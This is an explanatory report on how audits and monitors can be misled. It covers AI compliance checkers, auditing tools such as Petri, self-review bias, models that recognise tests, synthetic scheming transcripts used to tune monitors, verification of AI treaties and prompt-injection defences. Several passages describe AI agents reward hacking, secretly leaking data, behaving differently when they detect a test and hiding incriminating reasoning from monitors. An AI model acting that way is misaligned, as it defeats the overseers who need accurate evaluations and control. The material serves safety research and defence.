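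The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a reformed system that assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new payment system from that of the repeat measurements.

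The operator of an AI compliance checker may need next year's contract, even though the model does not. The operator also chooses the model, which can change the results. In Marino and colleagues' test, o3-mini rated compliance an average of 0.74 points higher than the experts on the five-point scale, while GPT-5 rated it 0.07 points lower. Half of the ten models were harsher than the experts on average, so LLMs are not inherently lenient. But an operator that wanted satisfied clients could pick a lenient model without telling it to favour anyone.

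Private companies run six of the 12 checkers that Tao and colleagues examined. The checkers are free, but several of their providers also sell legal advice or compliance software. That could bias the results in either direction, since a worried user may be more likely to buy advice than a reassured one. Tao and colleagues did not test for this. The Gujarat results apply more directly to a market in which AI companies pay for a certificate and can switch to another certifier.

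### Remedies

The most direct answer to selective description is to ask for specific evidence. Instead of accepting a claim that staff make every decision, a checker could require records of how often recruiters contact applicants who are not on the first page. Tao and colleagues recommend tying claims to evidence but did not test this. Wang's results give it some support, because the models usually accepted the documented explanation and rejected the undocumented one without being specifically told to. But companies also write their own documents. In Gujarat, the engineers took new measurements instead of relying on the factories' paperwork.

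Tao and colleagues also propose that checkers record the facts they received, their assumptions and the path to the conclusion. An outside auditor could then see that the recruitment company had never mentioned job applicants. The record could sometimes expose pressure too. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, in 67 to 75 percent of the cases where the false note misled the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. A reader could notice that the findings did not match the verdict. The smaller judges more often invented supporting evidence or stopped looking early, which would be harder to spot.

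An operator could also run a checker on several differently worded descriptions of the same system, though none of these studies tested this. Suppose a checker wrongly clears a high-risk system for one description in ten. A company that privately tries ten descriptions has about a 65 percent chance of being cleared at least once, if the errors are independent. A company can similarly draw many samples before a fairness audit and submit the best. If the operator runs the ten versions instead, it can refer the case to a person when the results disagree. Rewording cannot restore a fact that the company left out, so this would work better against favourable phrasing than against omission.

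Telling a model to be stricter is less promising. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings agreed less with the experts'. Gupta and colleagues suggest hiding the consequences from the judge, but they did not test this. Hiding them should have little downside, because a checker does not need to know a launch date to classify a system.

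The last remedy is to refuse appeals within the same conversation. Kim and Khashabi, who come closest to testing it, advise users to start a new session and present both answers for comparison. In their experiment, models given this comparison abandoned 31 percent of their correct answers, down from 45 percent, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, 56 percent instead of 66. The overall gain in accuracy was small.

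Companies still need a way to appeal, since the user who objected in Tao and colleagues' example was right. A new session could consider any new evidence without the earlier argument. It should also exclude the earlier verdict, because a previous score can remain in the context when a judge reviews a revised version, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out.

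## AI auditors and monitors that examine other AI systems

AI developers use language models to check other language models in two main ways. Before a release, an automated auditor gives the new model simulated conversations or tasks to see whether it misbehaves. Once the model is in use as an agent that runs commands, edits files or sends emails, a monitor reads the record of its actions and flags any that look dangerous.

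AI auditors and monitors get much of their evidence from the system they examine. An auditor sees the model's replies, and a monitor sees the agent's actions and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand. An agent's output can influence the monitor that reads it. People control other parts of what auditors and monitors see, such as the background material an auditor works from and the format of the record a monitor receives, and these can also change the verdict.

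### How Petri audits a model

Petri, a widely used auditing tool, combines three models. The auditor model invents a scenario and plays every part except that of the target, the model being tested. If the target opens a file, for example, the auditor makes up the contents. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour in question, from 1 to 10.

Scenarios that an AI auditor invents can look fake. Researchers at Anthropic found that auditors create more realistic scenarios when they can borrow from real code. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether giving an auditor extra material also changes what it finds.

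OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 each audited two coding agents, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made four auditor-target pairs. The audits covered three behaviours. In harmful compliance, the agent follows harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary tasks. In reward hacking, it uses an unintended workaround to appear to complete an impossible task. In sycophancy, it supports a bad code change because the user insists.

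Each pair ran 20 audits per behaviour in each of three conditions. The auditor had no extra material, a real codebase (an open-source tool that checks database scripts for security problems), or transcripts of the target taking a published test of similar behaviour. Three judge models from other developers scored every audit. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking.

| Auditor | Target | No material | Codebase | Transcripts |
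|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok audited another copy of itself, the score was 1.3 with the codebase and 9.1 with the transcripts. The target and judges were the same in both audits, so a reader who saw only one score could conclude that Grok almost never cheats or that it nearly always does, depending on which score it was.

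The codebase made little difference when GPT-5.6 was the auditor, because those scores were already close to the minimum of 1. The same auditor got much higher scores once it had transcripts, so the low scores didn't show that the targets were safe. A low score can mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor never found a situation in which the target would misbehave.

Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, but scores for some pairs of auditor and target still changed considerably. When GPT-5.6 was the auditor, giving it the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.35 to 5. Half of the harmful compliance comparison is missing because OpenAI's safeguards refused many of GPT-5.6's audits as a possible cybersecurity risk. These refusals occurred only when the auditor did not have the codebase, so the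 material an auditor receives can affect whether an audit runs.

### Why the scores changed

Slater and colleagues had expected the transcripts to help by showing the auditor how the target tends to behave. To check this, they reran the reward hacking audits and gave the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the published test. Most of the increase remained. The auditor had apparently learned what sort of situation leads models to cheat and needed little information about this particular target.

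They then repeated the comparison with reward hacking scenarios from the Anthropic research. The transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases lowered them in three of the four pairs. Neither effect was statistically significant with the Anthropic research's yes-or-no scoring, which is less sensitive than a ten-point scale. The effect of codebases therefore looks more general than that of transcripts, but the evidence for it comes from one behaviour and 20 audits per condition.

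The lower scores have two plausible explanations. The codebase may restrict the auditor to a scenario that offers less temptation to cheat, in which case the audit misses a real problem. Or the target may cheat less because the work looks real, in which case the audit without the codebase exaggerated the problem.

The judges' realism ratings slightly favour the second explanation. With the codebase, the ratings for reward hacking scenarios rose clearly for only two pairs, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.25 to 7.5 out of 10, and these were also the only pairs whose reward hacking scores fell sharply. However, no other pair had a reward hacking score high enough to fall sharply.

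### Who chooses the auditor's material

None of this involved a dishonest developer. Slater and colleagues chose a well-maintained codebase that was not famous, so that the auditor would be unlikely to know it by heart. A developer who supplies the codebase for an audit of its own model could instead choose one that favors the model. It would not have to alter the auditor, the target or the judge, and it could truthfully say that real code makes an audit more realistic.

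Giving the auditor a codebase could help a developer more than repeating the audit and reporting the best result. When Grok audited Grok without extra material, the average score was 4.8. Judging by the spread of the scores, a developer that ran ten sets of 20 such audits and published only the lowest average would expect to report about 3.9. Adding the codebase brought the average down to 1.3. A developer could also try several codebases in private and supply the one that produced the lowest score.

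An outside auditor can prevent this by choosing the material itself, for the same reason that it should draw its own sample in a fairness audit. If it needs the developer's code for realism, it can run the audit with and without that code and publish both results. Slater and colleagues also advise trying several auditor models first, since changing only the auditor raised DeepSeek's reward hacking score from 1.7 to 3.9.

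Human auditors also respond to what AI gives them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and people tried a wider range of attacks.

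However, the AI's suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and many people accepted its assessments and draft reports with little change. Human approval of an AI auditor's report is therefore weak protection if the auditor worked from one-sided material. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who use such reports. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a successful attack, details that would help a reader notice a gap.

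### Rating an action after taking it

The way to monitor an agent that takes the least compute is to ask it about its own work. After a model writes some code, for example, a developer can ask it in the same conversation whether the code is safe. The model has already processed the conversation, so answering takes little extra compute.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate an action. In the first, the user showed the action to the model in a fresh conversation. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user asked about it in a follow-up. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

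In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches (pieces of code) for real software problems and rated them, and the researchers used automated tests to check whether each patch worked. They measured the ratings by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. At 0.89, the model ranks 11 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99.

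The model's ratings of faulty patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, and faulty patches are the ones a monitor most needs to rate strictly.

Risk ratings also changed. The researchers planted comments in software projects that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the patches where this happened. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action afresh, but 0 after taking it. The opposite pattern was five to ten times less common.

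Simply telling a model that it wrote a patch does not have this effect. In fresh conversations, attributing the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more, especially if the model had actually produced it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently help.

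The cause of this leniency is still unknown. Khullar and colleagues compare it to the way people defend choices they have already made. It also resembles sycophancy, except that the model agrees with its own earlier message instead of the user's opinion. Khullar and colleagues stress that the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming, so a lenient self-review is not good evidence that a model is deliberately protecting itself.

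### Why tests on stored transcripts can overstate quality

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of transcripts with known answers. The actions in these transcripts usually come from other models or from people, so the test may not measure how the monitor rates its own actions. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own work. A developer who relied on such a test would expect a self-monitoring agent's ratings to be nearly perfect, but their AUROC might be closer to the 0.89 and 0.92 that GPT-5 achieved on its own code.

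The error also affects the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a developer blocks every patch rated below 5 because that rule caught 90 percent of the faulty patches in the stored set. If the agent rates its own faulty patches two points higher, a patch that would have received a 3 or 4 now passes.

Stored transcripts sometimes reveal the bias. Khullar and colleagues also wrote 200 fixed scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. Some models rated the risks lower when the action was presented as their own, although they had not produced it. But developers cannot rely on stored transcripts to reveal the bias, because on code the effect mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch.

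The simplest solution is to copy the transcript and the action into a fresh conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more compute because the monitor has to process the whole transcript again. Developers should also test a monitor on actions by the agent it will watch, in the format it will use.

These experiments used short tasks and models that are now more than a year old. Only the experiment on working and faulty patches had an objective answer for every item. The size of the bias in newer agents that work for hours is therefore uncertain, but using a fresh conversation is a small burden compared with the harm of approving a dangerous action.

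### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of real tasks, but recognises three-quarters of an auditor's tests and never misbehaves in those. The auditor will measure a rate of 1 percent. For a second model that misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and never recognises a test, the auditor will measure 2 percent. The first model will therefore look safer, even though it misbehaves twice as often in real tasks.

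Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Slater and colleagues suggest that a model may consider a crude workaround more acceptable in an obvious toy problem than in real work. An auditor therefore cannot correct for recognition by assuming that the true rate of misbehavior is higher than the measured rate.

It is hard to measure how often models recognise tests. The judges in the Petri experiments also scored each audit for signs that the target had recognised the test, and most scores were at the bottom of the scale. But a judge can score only what appears in the transcript, so a target that noticed the test and did not mention it would get the same low score as one that noticed nothing.

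OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the company's alignment results. OpenAI measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it rather than only the task. It separates this from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. The distinction is useful because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Both measures depend on what the model writes down, so they would miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't write that it has.

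Tests based on real work give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number and origin of the tasks make this better evidence about ordinary use than a few invented scenarios would be.

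But a lower detection rate would also reduce the number of flags. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if it caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 60 percent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by only a third. Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some improvement is likely, but the drop in flags may overstate it.

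### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

Experience with real use has led OpenAI to rely less on tests before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and released to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's actions, before it restored limited access. A monitor that checks one action at a time could miss a problem that becomes clear only over many steps.

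After the Hugging Face break-in that same month, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. By September it was monitoring all internal work in which Astra models used tools, including the models' written reasoning. Alerts go to people who can stop the work. OpenAI also added a similar system for customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says requires significant computing power.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's internal detection system as a series of layers. Probes read the model's internal activations, a second model reviews the agent's work, and an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow. People respond to the findings. The aim is to intervene before an incident gets worse.

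The company evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. Each kind of check makes up for a weakness in another. Recorded incidents are real, but somebody had to notice them, so a monitor could catch them all and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. Simulated attacks can include new kinds if their designers think of them. An audit of current traffic can find misbehaviour that the monitor missed in ordinary work, but only if the auditors use a more thorough method than the monitor's.

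OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and discusses where each falls short. All of these are OpenAI's accounts of its own products. The company has an interest in presenting its monitoring as effective, although it has also published unfavourable findings, including the one about Astra's written reasoning.

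Some monitors use evidence that the agent does not write. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal in models' internal activity accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it quickly enough to be used while the agent is working. Such probes do not rely on the agent to describe its actions honestly, but they require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

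*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another approach from OpenAI, in which a reasoning model examines users' responses to another model to find out what that model did wrong. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. But users can complain only about what they notice, so the approach should work better for catching an agent that deletes the wrong file than one that quietly copies a file elsewhere.

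### Monitors tuned on synthetic examples

Researchers developing monitors can collect few real examples of current models deceiving people on their own initiative. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, wrote a general description of scheming, in which an AI deceives people about its actions and intentions while pursuing harmful goals. They then had AI models use this description to produce 2,000 transcripts, half with scheming and half without.

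The researchers used two methods to produce the transcripts. In one, a model wrote an entire transcript and revised it after a second model judged how realistic it was. In the other, one model played the agent and another simulated the computer it worked on. The researchers used the results to choose instructions for monitors based on leading models. The monitors read users' messages and the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

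The test set consisted of 7,500 other transcripts, in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in real software environments. In half of them, the researchers gave the agent a secret harmful task, such as leaking account details, then removed that instruction from the transcript before the monitor read it. Software checked whether the agent had completed the secret task, so the correct answers did not depend on another model's ratings.

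The best monitors from the two sets of synthetic examples caught an average of 85.3 and 86.6 percent of the scheming as the false alarm rate went from 0 to 20 percent. Random guessing would catch an average of 10 percent. Examples written entirely by AI can therefore help build a monitor that works on agents running real code.

The test was easier than real use in some ways. The researchers left out the runs in which the agent failed to complete its secret task, about 49 percent of all runs with one. The agents also misbehaved because they were told to, and an agent that developed a harmful goal during training might act differently.

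False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because scheming should be much rarer than in a test set where half of the transcripts contain it. If agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and scheme in 10 of them, a false alarm rate of 5 percent produces about 5,000 false alarms a day. An operator with enough staff to investigate 100 alarms a day would need a rate of about 0.1 percent. A monitor's average detection rate across false alarm rates from 0 to 20 percent is weak evidence of how many of the 10 it would catch at 0.1 percent.

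Storf and colleagues got most of the improvement by trying 15 sets of instructions on three models and keeping the best combination. Further rewriting, by people or by software, mostly fitted the monitors to quirks of the synthetic examples, though human rewriting produced a small gain with one of the two sets of examples. They also tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts from the same environments as the test, and it scored 0.81, so unrealistic synthetic examples are probably not the only thing limiting the monitors.

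## Verifying AI agreements at sites the inspected party controls

If two countries agreed to limit their most powerful AI systems, each would want to check what the other was doing in its data centres. The inspected country would control the building, the chips, the power supply, the network and the staff, so it could influence nearly everything the inspectors saw or measured.

Countries have not yet made such an agreement, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the inspecting party the Verifier and the inspected party the Prover, because the inspected party tries to show that it complies, whether or not it does. The proposal covers only large-scale work, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months.

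### Accounting for the chips' time

The Verifier's basic method is compute accounting. The Prover declares which AI chips it has and what work they did. The Verifier estimates how much computing the chips could have supplied and how much the declared work needed. If the declared work used nearly all of the available computing, too little was left for a large hidden project. Baker and colleagues chose to track AI chips because the chips have few uses outside AI and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms fit on a small drive.

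The estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, for a total of 10 million chip-hours. The Verifier assumes that well-run chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and at that speed the declared work would take all 10 million. If the Prover's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent, the declared work takes only 8 million, and the Prover can use the other 2 million for hidden work while the Verifier's estimate still accounts for all 10 million.

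The opposite error hurts honest operators. An operator that reaches only 32 percent of theoretical speed could account for just 8 million of its 10 million chip-hours and would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier assume high efficiency, which leaves little room for cheating, and help honest operators reach that efficiency.

The Verifier has to establish four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known sites did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared sites. A Prover needs to deceive the Verifier about only one of these, and would probably choose the one where it is least likely to be caught.

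### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four points.

| Layer | Evidence | How the Prover could mislead the Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data that the chips used | Exploit a flaw in the chips, hide some records, or add chips that keep none |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Disguise the data or send it by an untapped route |
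| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements, checked against reruns of parts of the declared work | Exaggerate the declared work, or power some chips from an unmetered source |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Involve only a few loyal people, or send impostors to meet the Verifier |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Have staff agree on a false story |
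| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Vet and watch the people involved |

The chips' own records would be the most direct evidence of what they computed, but the Verifier would have to trust chips that the Prover operates and may have made. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and manufacturers usually cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already sold.

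Network taps avoid that problem, but they produce too much data to store. A tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to store a random sample or analyse the data immediately. Nobody has yet found a way to confirm from such data that the chips did only the declared work.

The value of a physical sensor depends on where it is. A power meter for a whole building also measures the cooling and other equipment, so the Verifier has to estimate how much power that equipment uses. Hidden work could use less power than the error in that estimate. Meters on individual chips would be more accurate, but the Verifier might need millions of them.

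The last three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to an office that the Verifier secures, where those employees can privately check declarations about their own work. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the Prover cannot tell from its length who reported something. But as companies automate more of AI development, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

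### How much work a power meter can miss

Physical measurements can also mislead, because the Prover controls the activity that the sensor measures. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work a power meter could miss even if nobody tampered with it. The energy a chip needs for each operation varies with the data and with settings that the Prover controls, so the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of work.

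In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of a chip's capacity while its total energy use matched that of an honest run. They calculated that a Prover could hide at most 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 percent because they measured capacity in the number format of the declared work, and hidden work can use a faster format.

Under several further conditions, the limit would fall to 5.9 percent. One is that the Verifier can observe the chip's clock speed, but no method for doing this is ready to use. Without that observation, the limit would stay at about 100 percent even if the declared work were rerun. If the 5.9 percent figure applied to a whole site with 100,000 chips, the hidden work would still equal the output of about 5,900 chips, which is large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition.

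These results come from one type of chip, measured with its built-in energy counter. An external meter would probably be less informative, because it would also measure power lost before reaching the chip. But the 116 percent limit assumes that every factor favors the Prover at once, which may be impossible in practice. The calculation uses only total energy, and Baker and colleagues suggest also comparing how power use changes over time, which might reveal more.

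### Sites that nobody declared

Sensors don't help at a site the Verifier doesn't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that monitoring chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how large a site could be and still stay hidden, measuring size by the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A set of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

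Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if the Prover hides it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their estimate for unconcealed sites relies on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A site with 5,000 chips could therefore be large enough to break an agreement but too small to recognise from space. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, and propose tracking chips from manufacture to disposal. Inspectors would check random samples for whether the chips were where their owners said. Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for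 after further tracing.

### Why independence matters

Suppose three layers of verification each miss a violation 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the same deception defeats all three, that rate could be as high as 30 percent.

An undeclared site makes chip records, network taps and power meters all fail together. Baker and colleagues add chip tracking to these layers to address this, but a Prover that diverted chips before tracking began could still get past all three. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies also fail, it is more likely to be for different reasons. A secret site needs builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, any of whom might talk.

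More layers also mean more false alarms, as with the seven tests of a company's fairness sample. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier respond to an unclear finding in stages, first asking for clarification and then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown.

### Seals, cameras and visits at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long faced the same problem at nuclear facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes a nuclear safeguards system with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The cameras and sensors produce encrypted data. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or moved equipment, but it does not keep anyone out.

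Baker and colleagues describe other IAEA practices that would suit data centres. Inspectors compare a building with its plans, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms. They read the monitoring devices on site while the owner's staff watch, and the owner may examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

Cameras and seals cover the time between visits, and inspectors can check the devices for tampering when they visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes periodic and surprise inspections of data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A surprise visit gives the Prover little time to prepare, whereas Meta could clean up its Ad Library because it knew roughly what regulators would search for.

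Data centres may have to use ordinary cameras at first. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), cameras built to the IAEA's standard would be ideal but are not for sale. The paper suggests a commercial model with digital certificates, but found no confirmation that it records the time and place in its footage. Without a reliable time stamp, old footage could pass for new.

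Seals also prove less about chips than about nuclear material. An intact seal is good evidence that uranium is still in its container or that chips are still in their rack, but the sealed chips could be doing forbidden work. Seals are more useful for chips that an agreement requires the Prover to switch off, especially if a meter confirms that the chips use no power. Even in the nuclear field, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspections.

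### Where automated analysis fits

Researchers already use software to look for data centres in satellite images, but AI inspectors do not yet verify any AI agreement. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to examine a Prover's models, data and code: fixed software tests, human auditors and AI agents. An agent could design new tests as it learned more, and the Verifier could then erase the agent's memory of the Prover's secrets. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough, so they designed their methods to work without agents.

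In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a country's models without revealing their details. They say this would depend on favourable developments in the technology. An AI inspector would also have to read code and data the Prover had written, which could contain planted instructions or misleading comments like those aimed at code scanners.

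### Objections and replies

Governments and companies may refuse to let a rival examine models that are worth stealing. Baker and colleagues say the analysis could be done in a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The Verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the Prover would control what information left the cluster, perhaps allowing only a "pass" or "fail". Hiding audit queries cryptographically protects the auditor's questions, but this arrangement could also protect the Prover's data.

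Each side may also distrust whoever makes the sensors. The Prover may fear that a device contains spying equipment, and the Verifier that it reports false readings. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, public designs that both sides examine and letting each side take apart a random sample of the devices.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that needs no processor that both sides trust. It would create cryptographic fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre and send only these to the Verifier. Optical splitters would let the Prover see everything the device sent. The Verifier could later choose fingerprints at random and require the Prover to submit the matching records to a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, checking 3,200 would give a 96 percent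 chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it, and they estimate that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the work itself. It works only if guards and inspections keep the Prover from carrying the results out another way.

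Replacing four million H100 chips with more secure ones would also be expensive, costing about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues therefore see an advantage in external devices that fit existing chips. One sensor per server rack would cost less than one per chip but would make it easier to hide work.

Much of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues accept that a Prover could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they suggest that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Those inspections would require the Prover to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an AI agreement, states could presume that a party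 that refuses to cooperate is violating the rules, as they can in nuclear verification.

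## Defences that apply to many kinds of monitor

Some defences suit only one kind of evidence, such as removing comments from code or testing whether a sample given to an auditor is representative. Others can protect almost any monitor built on an LLM. Researchers developed many of these for AI agents, where the main danger is that planted text makes the agent do something harmful, such as sending out private data. The danger for a monitor is a wrong verdict, so some of the protection doesn't carry over.

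### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others. OpenAI ranks the system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally tool messages, which carry material from outside programs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A monitor's operator would put the monitor's instructions in the system message and the evidence in a tool message.

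In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to apply this ranking. During training, a second model wrote low-ranked messages that conflicted with the rules and revised them whenever GPT-5-Mini resisted. A short program graded each response, so GPT-5-Mini could not earn a reward by persuading an AI judge. The model's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. It rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in material that agents read, but only from 88 to 91 percent on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a similar training method that cut the success rate of attacks by up to 20 percentage points.

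The training made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent. Such training can also teach a model to refuse too much, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without those requests, the model's helpfulness score was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

Another limit of ranking is that it covers only instructions. A comment falsely stating that a security team has approved the code contains no instruction to overrule, so the model still has to judge whether the comment is true.

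Marking untrusted text takes less work because it needs no training. However, tags alone did little in Akdemir and Levy's résumé experiments, and Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to beat defences including spotlighting, the best-known marking method. Extra reminders can also do harm. Guo and colleagues added simple safeguards to their trained model, such as repeating the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. Small gains in robustness came with larger losses in ability, and some safeguards made both worse.

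### Restricting what the reader can return

Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and limit the damage it can then do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In one, a "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can return only an answer in a fixed format, such as a number. A second model plans the work and uses the tools, but never sees the untrusted text.

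For résumé screening, they suggest giving each résumé to a separate copy of the model, which returns a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary software then ranks the candidates. An instruction planted in one résumé cannot reach the copies that read the others, so it cannot make them mark down rivals.

These designs work well for agents. CaMeL separates the models in this way and also tracks where each piece of data came from. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks on a standard agent benchmark while completing about as many tasks as an agent without the defence.

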